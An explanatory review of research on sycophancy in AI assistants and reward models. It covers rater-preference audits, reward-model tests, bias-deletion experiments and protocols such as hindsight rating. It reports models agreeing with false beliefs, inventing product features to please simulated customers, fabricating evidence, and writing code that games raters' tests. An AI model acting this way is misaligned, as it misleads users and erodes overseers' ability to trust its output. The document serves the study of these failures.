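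Pairs in which only one answer was flagged are closer to mixed pairs. When only one answer was flagged for inappropriate agreement, people preferred it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Arena and about half the time in Community Alignment. When only one was flagged for inappropriate pushback, they preferred it 41% of the time in HH-RLHF, 26% in Arena and 39% in Community Alignment. So people penalize an assistant for contradicting a user who is right more than they reward one for agreeing with a user who is wrong, although the difference is slight in HH-RLHF.

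Much of raters' apparent preference for agreement is a preference for answers that accept correct claims, which a good reward model should learn. This is the main reason to doubt the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like flattery.

A tilt of 58% can still do harm. If it held in every mixed pair, training at pressure 5 would raise agreement with false beliefs from 30% to 68%. The audit doesn't show whether the tilt is that uniform, because it pools thousands of different pairs into one tally, which can mislead, as it did in the tree-climbing case.

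Moral claims cover the user's judgments of other people, as when a tenant feels entitled to use several fake accounts to ruin the ratings of a landlord who ignored black mould. On invalid moral claims, where agreement is wrong, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, well above their margin for valid factual claims. This is the largest Arena margin that Bhattacharjee and colleagues list for any type of claim, although they write that the preference for validation is often largest where agreement is appropriate.

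The −2.3% for the same claims in Community Alignment is uncertain, because the breakdown has no error bars and includes any slice with more than 100 comparisons. A slice near that minimum would have a margin of error above 10 points. Community Alignment's annotators in the United States showed the opposite preference, with the more agreeable answer winning by 10.1 points when the user had a fact wrong. That result is also uncertain, since it rests on 375 comparisons from about 125 choices.

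### Who was choosing, and for whom

Arena voters usually judge answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request. Community Alignment's annotators worked on a project about differing values, which may have put them in a more reflective mood. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these roles help explain why the margins differ, and recommend more representative pools of annotators as one remedy.

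The pattern also fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who label answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models, but it doesn't test that conjecture because the datasets differ in other ways. Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and more users who plainly don't want disagreement. Community Alignment has far more conversations about how users see themselves (37% of the total, against about 10% in Arena). The answers also came from different models. To isolate the effect of the rater's role, researchers would have to show the same pairs to raters in different roles.

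How the user asks seems to matter as much as what they claim. The margin for agreeable answers was generally higher when the user was defensive or had treated the matter as settled. When Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often, by 3.5 points, which suggests that they wanted the criticism. Between low and high stakes, the margin for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, so there is no common pattern for the dangers of a mistake.

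These margins are all correlations. The more agreeable answer in a pair may also be longer, clearer or more helpful, and the Meta audit doesn't adjust for these differences. The regression by Sharma and colleagues adjusts for 22 other features but doesn't account for whether the user is right. Nobody has yet combined the two analyses, although both could use the same labels.

### How far to trust the grader

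Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated much of the grading with two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preferred answers scored as more agreeable in all three datasets whichever model did the grading. The margin was 7.1% to 10.6% in HH-RLHF, 8.6% to 10.2% in Arena and 1.5% to 3.4% in Community Alignment.

The graders agreed much less on individual pairs. When asked which of two answers was more agreeable, with ties allowed, any two graders gave the same verdict only 54% to 61% of the time. They gave the same verdict more often, 71% to 78% of the time, on whether an answer contained inappropriate agreement, but the default grader flagged 42% of answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 31%.

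The effect of grading errors on the margins depends on the kind of error. Random errors would shrink the margins, since a grader that labelled answers at random would find none, so the true preference for agreement would be larger than the table suggests. Errors shared by all three models could raise or lower the margins. If all three mistake polish for validation, for instance, the margin partly measures a preference for polish. The checks against human labels don't settle how errors affect the margins, because they mainly tested the yes-or-no flag. The headline margins come from the finer scale of 0 to 6, on which the grader tended to confuse neighbouring types of answer, and a one-step error can turn a tie into a win.

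The split by validity depends even more on the grader, because a language model also decided which moral claims were invalid. Someone could reasonably dispute its label for a quarrel between a tenant and a landlord, though this is a small worry for a claim about lightning.

### Comfort, praise and advice

Users who ask for advice often don't state a belief that a grader could check. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that a person wants to keep up in company. Their test suite, ELEPHANT, tests for five behaviours: emotional validation, moral endorsement, indirect language, suggestions that leave the user's situation unchanged, and acceptance of the user's framing.

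GPT-4o does the labelling. It matched the majority label of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on 150 examples of each behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues also applied these measures to four preference datasets and found that preferred answers had higher rates of social sycophancy than rejected ones. The differences were statistically significant but, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, small. In an earlier version of the comparison, which used 1,404 requests for advice from three datasets, preferred and rejected answers differed on only two behaviours, emotional validation and indirect language.

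Those are the two that Cheng and colleagues describe as matters of wording. The others concern what the answer tells the user. So the earlier comparison shows that raters liked kind and tentative phrasing, but it does not show that they liked answers that left a bad premise unchallenged.

*FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test for longer conversations, objects that ELEPHANT's scorers count warmth as sycophancy. For the paper, a model wrote cold replies designed to score as low as possible on validation, indirectness and framing. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate check on whether the assistant had given the user an appropriate amount of validation. A reward model trained to satisfy ELEPHANT's scorers might therefore learn to favor curt replies.

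Unlike audits of existing data, experiments can deliberately vary flattery and measure how people react. Myra Cheng and colleagues did this with 2,405 participants in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in 2026. The participants received advice on conflicts with other people. They rated sycophantic advice more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to seek it again, even though it made them less inclined to act well towards others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues see this preference as an incentive for sycophancy to persist.

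Like Arena's voters, the participants were judging advice for themselves, and the topic was the one on which those voters favored agreement most. Two very different methods therefore suggest that ratings have a weakness when people judge advice about their own personal conflicts. Developers who think good advice should help people repair their relationships now have evidence that high ratings reflect something else.

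### From a small preference to a reward model

If raters' choices lean only slightly towards unwarranted agreement, some of the sycophancy in finished assistants may have another source. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for such a source in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy, giving nine comparisons of a model before and after preference training. Sycophancy rose in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

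Most of Tülu 3's sycophancy on ELEPHANT was present before preference training. Its score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example conversations, and then fell slightly to 73.7% after preference training.

Yang and colleagues also examined the training data using a model's internal activations rather than a language model's judgments. They recorded the activations when the model gave the answer that agreed with a user and when it gave the other answer, and took the average difference as a direction for sycophancy. Adding that direction to the activations made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic on new questions but barely changed OLMo 3. They then measured how far each training text pointed in that direction. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers pointed further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones.

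The preference data therefore favoured sycophancy, but training on it changed behaviour little. This is only partly reassuring, because these pipelines train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model for it to exploit. Developers of open models also often let language models pick the winners, so the chosen answers may not reflect human preferences. Larger commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the example conversations. Yang and colleagues say they cannot rule out that a human bias entered the commercial models during that training and passed to the small models through these conversations.

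A reward model can also become more biased than its raters, as one did with answer length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, there may be good reasons to prefer the agreeing answers, but a reward model trained on it may still learn to reward agreement more broadly. They did not train a reward model on the comparisons they audited, so the size of this effect is unknown.

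In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons between an agreeing answer and a disagreeing one, the user is right in 800 and wrong in 200. Raters pick the agreeing answer 70% of the time when the user is right and 45% of the time when the user is wrong. They lean towards the truth in both groups, but agreement still wins 650 of the 1,000 comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong will score the agreeing answer ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62 higher everywhere, including on the false beliefs, where raters preferred the correction 55% of the time.

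Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose auditing the data by type of claim and reweighting it to keep the pressure to agree from building up where users need correcting. In the example, giving both groups equal weight cuts the lead to 0.30. To remove it, the developer would have to give the users who are wrong 80% of the weight. The reward model would then no longer favour agreement with false beliefs, but it would also give the same score to agreeing with a user who is right and contradicting them.

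## Tests of trained reward models

A reward model may exaggerate its raters' preferences, so the surest way to find out whether it favours agreement is to test it directly. A researcher takes a message in which the user is mistaken, has the reward model score one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, and compares the scores. Researchers at Anthropic did this with a commercial reward model in 2023, and two university teams did it with open ones in 2026.

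### Anthropic's reward model in 2023

Sharma and colleagues had access to the reward model behind Claude 2 because they worked at Anthropic. The company had trained the model on human judgments of helpfulness, including the HH-RLHF comparisons, and on AI judgments of harmlessness.

Best-of-N sampling with this reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, wrong answers and misattributed poems, but reinforcement learning with it made misattributions more common. Sharma and colleagues also tracked a third kind, biased feedback, in which the assistant judges an argument more kindly when the user likes it. They report no decrease in biased feedback under best-of-N sampling, and it increased during reinforcement learning. In an older assistant trained against a different reward model, biased feedback and wrong answers increased, while misattributions showed no clear trend.

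Best-of-N and reinforcement learning probably had opposite effects on misattributions because best-of-N applied the reward model to an older Claude model's answers to the test messages, while reinforcement learning applied it to Anthropic's mix of training prompts. The assistant then carried whatever habits it learned in training over to the poems. Best-of-N is therefore the cleaner test of the reward model, although reinforcement learning produces a model closer to the one users get. Sharma and colleagues also note that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed the behaviour by the end of training, which didn't happen.

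The opening request for truth made the same reward model select less sycophantic answers, and it takes almost no effort to add. But it is a rather fragile fix, because Sharma and colleagues wrote a different request for each kind of sycophancy, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

### The misconception experiment

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the reward model would rank a well-written falsehood above the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a public test of common falsehoods and a podcast about health myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. The team sorted all 266 into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2 how likely each was to be true. They range from the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, in the easiest level, to the belief that all cells have a nucleus, in the hardest.

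In each test, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The reward model scores three kinds of answer:

- a bare correction written by a person, such as "I don't think that's right."
- a helpful correction, which is a paragraph explaining why the user is wrong
- an agreeing answer, which is a paragraph arguing that the user is right

To get persuasive answers that agreed with the reader, Sharma and colleagues told an older model to deceive the reader subtly, sampled 4,096 answers, and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

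The agreeing answer beat the bare correction 95% of the time, but much of the difference may be a preference for explanations, since a bare correction tells the user almost nothing. Helpful corrections usually beat the agreeing answers, though on the hardest level the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. That comparison favored the falsehood, because only the agreeing paragraph had been selected from 4,096 attempts. The experiment is best read as a stress test, rather than as an estimate of how often the reward model would prefer ordinary sycophantic answers.

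People had trouble with the same paragraphs. Sharma and colleagues showed each pair of agreeing answer and helpful correction to five crowdworkers, collecting 1,330 judgments in total, and told them not to look anything up. The crowdworkers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as difficulty rose. The misconceptions were attributed to other users, so the crowdworkers had no belief of their own to defend unless they shared the misconception. Many of their errors probably came from not knowing the facts or from being persuaded by the paragraph. Sharma and colleagues conclude that non-expert ratings alone may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

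The user states a view in every condition of the experiment, so a reward model that scored the deceptive paragraph highly for its persuasiveness alone would produce the same results as one that favoured agreement with the user. Some items are also open to dispute, especially at the hardest level, which includes the claims that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking and that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that some of its statements may be true. For any that are, the agreeing answer deserved the higher score.

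Difficulty also reflected the uncertainty of Claude 2, the language model behind the assistant. It gave 84% of the misconceptions less than a 5% chance of being true, so the hardest eighth consists of claims it was less certain were false. The reward model's results were worst on these claims.

The harsher best-of-N test described earlier used the same misconceptions. The reward model chose a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the hardest ones, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer. Adding a request for truth helped, but the result was still far from the ideal. Claude 2 judged the answers and counted one as truthful only if it clearly refuted the misconception, so some of the answers counted as sycophantic may have been evasive rather than wrong. That can't explain the gap between the two scorers, though, because Claude 2's judgments also defined the ideal scorer.

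### Reward gaps on false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap by comparing the average scores of two groups of answers to each prompt. They told a language model to support the user's stance in 64 answers and to put accuracy first in another 64. In one of the prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

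The positive gaps mentioned earlier, on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, came from three open reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons without AI feedback. The rate was similar at all three sizes. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer at the start.

Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts. A developer who looked only at the average over the whole test might conclude that the reward model works well and miss the roughly one-third of prompts on which it would train the policy toward agreement.

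In their second experiment, Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and ran best-of-N on each group. The answers came from a different language model, which was not told to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. Their theorems guarantee this link only under light optimization, but the sign of the gap still predicted the direction of change well as optimization increased. They also compared the same language model with an existing version trained by reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic.

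The size of the problem is less certain than its direction. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone and length of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for either. They acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. Some prompts also don't clearly involve a false belief. One of the three whose scores they plot is "What is your favorite color?", followed by the user's guess that the answer is blue, and an assistant that agreed would hardly mislead anyone.

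### Right hints and wrong hints

A test that uses only mistaken users can't distinguish a reward model that defers to everyone from one that is bad at recognising the truth. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases in *One Bias After Another*. They used questions with one right answer and several wrong ones from four public datasets covering maths, reasoning and general knowledge. They kept only the questions for which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion, then added a hint from the user towards either the right answer or a wrong one.

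The tests covered five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which ranked first at the time on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The fourth comes from AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model built on the language model DeBERTa. The table gives the share of questions on which each model followed the user's hint. An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

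| Reward model | Followed a wrong hint | Followed a right hint | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |

Even the best of these models switched away from a right answer on nearly a quarter of the questions because the user suggested a wrong one. Agreement bias therefore persists in strong open reward models. All four newer models did better than DeBERTa, but unevenly. AllenAI's model followed wrong hints almost as often as DeBERTa did. This makes its near-perfect score on right hints less impressive, since a reward model that always sided with the user would score 100% in both columns.

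Deference alone does not explain DeBERTa's results. Even when the user supplied the right answer, DeBERTa got 40% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and keeping only the questions a model first answered correctly does not remove those lucky guesses. In a separate maths test, DeBERTa chose the correct one of two solutions 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. It may have had little relevant knowledge to begin with, so comparing it with newer models mixes a change in deference with a change in competence. Skywork-Llama-8B has the same problem to a lesser degree, with 11% of its correct answers becoming wrong after a right hint. Some of the apparent deference is probably instability when the prompt changes.

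The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but start from different language models. Their rates on wrong hints range from 24% to 43%, so the starting model must matter too. A better starting model may therefore reduce the bias even if the raters stay the same. The larger models in the tests by Shapira and colleagues showed no such reduction, but those models also differed in training data and architecture.

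Topic also made a large difference. Skywork-Llama-8B followed wrong hints on 51% of maths questions but only 12% of the general questions in a dataset called PlausibleQA. For AllenAI's model, the figures were 76% and 27%. The answers in the test template only name an option, so the reward model has to judge a sum without seeing the working. The gap may arise because reward models rely on the user most when they are least certain of the answer. Fein and colleagues did not test this, but it is consistent with Claude 2's reward model doing worst on the hardest misconceptions.

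A hint also puts a particular answer into the text, regardless of who gives the hint. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models also move towards wrong answers attributed to sources other than the user, especially sources presented as reliable. When the user and another source supported different wrong answers, the models chose the other source's answer more often. The study tested models that write answers, and reward models may behave differently, but the result suggests that hint tests of reward models need a control in which someone other than the user makes the same claim. If the scores moved just as far, the problem would be too much weight on whatever the prompt contains, and a fix that targets the tendency to please the user would not solve it.

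The writing style of the answers can also distort such tests. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.37 for one combination. If one language model wrote the agreeing answers and another wrote the corrections, higher scores for the first model's style could be mistaken for agreement bias.

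Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from short factual questions, where a researcher can look up the right answer. These tests barely cover moral claims and personal conflicts, where human raters showed some of their strongest preferences for agreement. Researchers also can't detect undeserved praise with multiple-choice questions.

### Deleting a bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases from the reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from the last list. Some features of an answer, such as its length, may correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, with longer answers lying further along it. Deleting that direction removes the information about length before the model computes the score.

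To find the direction for length, they took pairs of correct solutions to the same maths problems, one concise and one padded. They averaged the activations for each kind, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction p and the activations for a new answer h. The edited activations are

h′ = h − (p·h)p

where p·h measures how far the answer lies along the direction. If the activations had only two numbers and the first one tracked length, the edit would set the first to zero and leave the second alone. This is called null-space projection.

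When the final score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h)

The edit subtracts an amount proportional to how strongly the feature is present, and w·p is how much the reward model was adding to the score for it. If the reward model was lowering scores for the feature, w·p is negative and the edit restores the lost points. A developer needs examples of the feature but doesn't have to know whether the bias raises or lowers scores.

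The newer reward models have the opposite length bias from the older one, DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one, first with a concise correct solution and then with a version more than twice as long. Padding raised DeBERTa's rate from 49.5% to 83.7%, so DeBERTa was largely rewarding length. Padding lowered the rate for all four newer models, and for AllenAI's it fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to stop them favouring long answers. Some penalty for padding may be reasonable, but these models ranked a shorter wrong answer above a padded correct one far too often.

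The newer models' penalty on longer answers is an over-correction. It appeared only in pairs with the same content and different lengths. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, these models' scores still rose with length, perhaps because longer answers there are often better. A developer could likewise miss an over-correction against agreement by checking whether agreeing answers score higher overall, without separating users who are right from users who are wrong.

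Deleting the length direction lowered DeBERTa's rate with padded solutions to 46.6%, close to its rate with concise ones, and raised AllenAI's to 75.5%. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. The edit also worked under best-of-64, on prompts not used to find the direction. There, Fein and colleagues compared it with an earlier method by Huang and colleagues, which adjusts scores using the overall relationship between length and reward. When they pooled all the answers, the earlier method reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation was 0.12 with the earlier method, 0.10 with no correction, and 0.04 with the direction deleted.

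Deletion also nearly eliminated the reward models' penalty for hedging. Before the edit, they strongly preferred "The answer is X" to the same answer with an admission of uncertainty, even when X was wrong. Adding that admission to a correct answer reduced how often they chose it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. This bias could make sycophancy worse, because it puts a tentative correction at a disadvantage against a confident endorsement. Deletion sharply reduced DeBERTa's position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in a list, but made little difference to some of the newer models.

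None of the three edits did much damage elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edits and between 69.3% and 70.1% after them.

### Why deletion failed for agreement

Fein and colleagues built the direction for agreement in the same way, by comparing answers that agreed with a user's suggestion with answers that didn't. They deleted it from all five reward models and tested each model on all four datasets. The models followed wrong hints less often in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. In all 17, they also followed right hints less often on questions they had first got wrong, and this drop was always larger than the drop in following wrong hints.

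On a set of varied reasoning tasks, deletion reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of following wrong hints from 36.5% to 16.0%, which would look like a success on a test that included only mistaken users. But on questions where the model needed help and the user supplied the right answer, its rate of accepting that answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In maths, AllenAI's model followed wrong hints more often after deletion (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and right ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

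The formula for the edited score suggests why. It resembles the penalty r − λ·A that Shapira and colleagues derived, with the position along the agreement direction in place of the detector A. But their penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, while deletion applies to every prompt, so it also removes the reward for agreeing with a user who is right. Whether an answer agrees with the user is often evidence about whether it is true, so it makes sense for a reward model to use it when the model can't work out the answer itself. Length is different, because padding a correct solution doesn't make it more correct.

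A similar problem appeared when Fein and colleagues deleted the directions for an answer's stated confidence. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, this raised the correlation between the confidence level the reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, full deletion cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Deleting a feature helps when it mostly carries bias but does harm when it also carries useful information.

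A developer would want to delete only unwarranted agreement, and Fein and colleagues checked whether the reward models represent it separately. They trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to tell agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. Its score is how often it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Classifiers separating long answers from short ones scored between 0.996 and 1 on the four newer models, but those separating the two kinds of agreement scored between 0.49 and 0.77 on the five models. Most of the models therefore have no single direction that marks agreement as unwarranted and that a developer could delete.

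The exception, Skywork-Qwen-8B, scored 0.77 and also best distinguished right hints from wrong ones in the first test. The five models rank in the same order on both measures, although two are nearly tied on the first and five models are too few to prove much. This suggests that the better a reward model can detect that the user is wrong, the better it resists wrong hints. If so, making it more knowledgeable, or giving it the evidence it needs to check a claim, may help more than training it to penalize agreement. Fein and colleagues failed with deletion, but they tried it only on the last set of activations, so more elaborate edits or a reward model trained differently from the start might still work.

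## Experiments that change who judges and how

Factual knowledge may keep human raters from siding with a false belief, as it seems to do for reward models. A rater may pick the answer that calls the oak safe out of kindness, because they believe the saying about lightning, or because they can't check the answer. A new annotation protocol helps only if it addresses the cause behind the rater's choice. Few of the experiments so far measured agreement bias.

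### Raters who did not write the prompt

A user who thinks lightning never strikes twice will probably still think so a minute later, when comparing two answers. If that user judges the answers, every choice in the oak pair comes from someone who holds the false belief. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling. They conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labelling by independent raters, who may not share the user's mistake.

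Suppose people who believe the saying pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time and everyone else picks it 40% of the time. Author-coupled labelling then gives the agreeing answer a win rate of 80% and a lead of ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 in the reward model. If only 30% of independent raters believe the saying, the win rate drops to 52% and the lead to 0.08. But if 90% of them believe it, the win rate is still 76% and the lead 1.15. Independent raters therefore help less when a mistake is more common. Using them also doesn't remove the bias that comes from kindness, which is why the non-believers in this example still pick the false answer 40% of the time.

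Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. Schulman also says that the choice between using the same person and using different people for these tasks is understudied. Nobody seems to have tested his conjecture directly since, so there is only suggestive evidence, such as the contrast between the three preference datasets.

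Asking a stranger to pretend to be the user, as HH-RLHF did, may not make them much more detached than a real user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the advice experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, one study had people imagine themselves in a conflict and another had people talk to an assistant live. Both groups rated the quality of sycophantic advice about 9% higher. The studies differed in other ways, and the comparison includes no outside raters, but it gives no sign that imagining a conflict protects people from flattery.

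Lambert, in *Preference Data*, considers it impractical to have one person write the prompts and another label the responses when a conversation has several turns, because someone has to write the next message as soon as the assistant replies.

Independent raters may also miss things that only the writer knows. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), researchers asked people which of 27 emotions they had expressed in their own posts, then had other people label the same posts. Agreement was poor, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators from the writer's own group did only slightly better than outsiders. Strangers judging whether a reply to a grieving user was too soft may therefore be guessing how the user felt.

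### Judging after the outcome

Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to predict how it will turn out. The advice influences that prediction, so a policy can earn a higher score by making the rater optimistic, even when the optimism is unjustified.

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters the consequences of advice before they rate it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so a language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next. The simulator may get the outcome wrong, but it works from the facts rather than the policy's claims, so the policy can't change the outcome by describing things more favorably.

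The main experiment takes place in an imaginary shop. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution and must choose among three products or buy nothing. The assistant can see each product's price and eight features, while the customer has to ask. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the simulator, and its choices supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

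When the simulated customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the customers rated it after seeing the simulated outcome, satisfaction and true value both rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Participants read answers generated in advance, made their decision, and only then learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

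| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who collects ordinary ratings. People liked the two assistants about equally before they learned the outcome, although one led most of its customers to a decision they regretted. For that assistant, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between immediate satisfaction and the true value of the decision.

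This is good evidence that hindsight can make an assistant more honest about facts that a customer will soon discover. It's weaker evidence about agreement bias, because the customers had requirements rather than opinions. Liang and colleagues' one direct measure of sycophancy comes from TrustLLM, a general test suite on which a lower score is better. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the version trained on hindsight ratings 0.667. Hindsight training did best, as hoped, but the differences are small and reported without margins of error. Another limitation is that all the training raters were simulated.

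Hindsight might mislead raters even in the oak case. Suppose that lightning hits the tree in one storm out of a thousand. If each rater sees one simulated storm, 999 out of 1,000 will see the user finish the afternoon dry and unharmed, and the answer that calls the oak safe will look fine. A developer could show the risk instead of a single outcome, but then raters would have to weigh a small probability of death, which people find hard. Undeserved praise for a poem may never have an outcome that anyone could simulate. Liang and colleagues expect that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

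Real delays also add noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of cases. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much" better (74%) than when they had called it "slightly" better (59%). A trial of delayed judgment therefore needs a control group that judges again without learning anything new, so that the developer doesn't mistake ordinary inconsistency for the benefit of hindsight.

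### Helping raters check the answer

Raters who can't recognise a false answer need facts more than distance or time. Sharma and colleagues told their crowdworkers not to look anything up, and the harder misconceptions misled them.

The simplest way to help raters is to show them the right answer. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a protocol in which annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical field saw two anonymous answers next to a reference answer. They could call a tie or reject both. The researchers used these judgments to audit finished models, but the same protocol could supply training comparisons for prompts with known answers. A developer with reference answers for every prompt hardly needs raters to spot falsehoods, so the harder test is whether people can judge well with imperfect help.

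Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, show how quickly good raters can become unable to judge a model's output reliably. In the first task, a model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

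Wen and colleagues compared the raters' verdicts with the truth before and after training the models by reinforcement learning. They trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built on judgments by people who had worked without a time limit, and another with a reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, a stand-in for the few simple tests that raters tend to write.

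| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted as right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely got better at the tasks, but raters approved their work more often. In the first row, the raters' judgments became less accurate than a coin toss. The raters were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Training with a reward based on the true answers misled raters far less, so the problem was the original reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

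The first two rows also allow an unplanned comparison of protocols. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, often quickly, while the untimed raters judged answers to other people's questions as carefully as they could. Training on the careful judgments raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 24.1 points, and training on Arena votes raised it by 23.5. The two sets of judgments cover different material, so the comparison is imperfect, but it provides no evidence that patient, independent raters would be enough.

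Training can also produce answers that get past the tools raters use to check them. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test its raters ran. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, yet the raters' own tests caught errors only in the untrained model's program. The trained model's code was also more tangled, so the raters relied more on those tests.

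None of the questions came with a user's opinion, so Wen and colleagues measured correctness rather than agreement bias. On the reading task, the trained model made up statistics and quoted selectively, and raters found its fabricated evidence more convincing than the untrained model's. This still matters for sycophancy, because an agreeing answer with fabricated evidence is harder to reject than one that only flatters.

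Stronger forms of help use a second model. In critique, that model points out possible errors in an answer before the rater judges it. In debate, two models argue for different answers and the rater decides which made the better case. For example, a critic could tell a rater who believes lightning never strikes the same place twice that it strikes tall trees repeatedly. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A fair test would also have to train a policy on the assisted raters' judgments, since the policy might learn to make errors that the critic overlooks, much as the programming model learned to pass the raters' tests.

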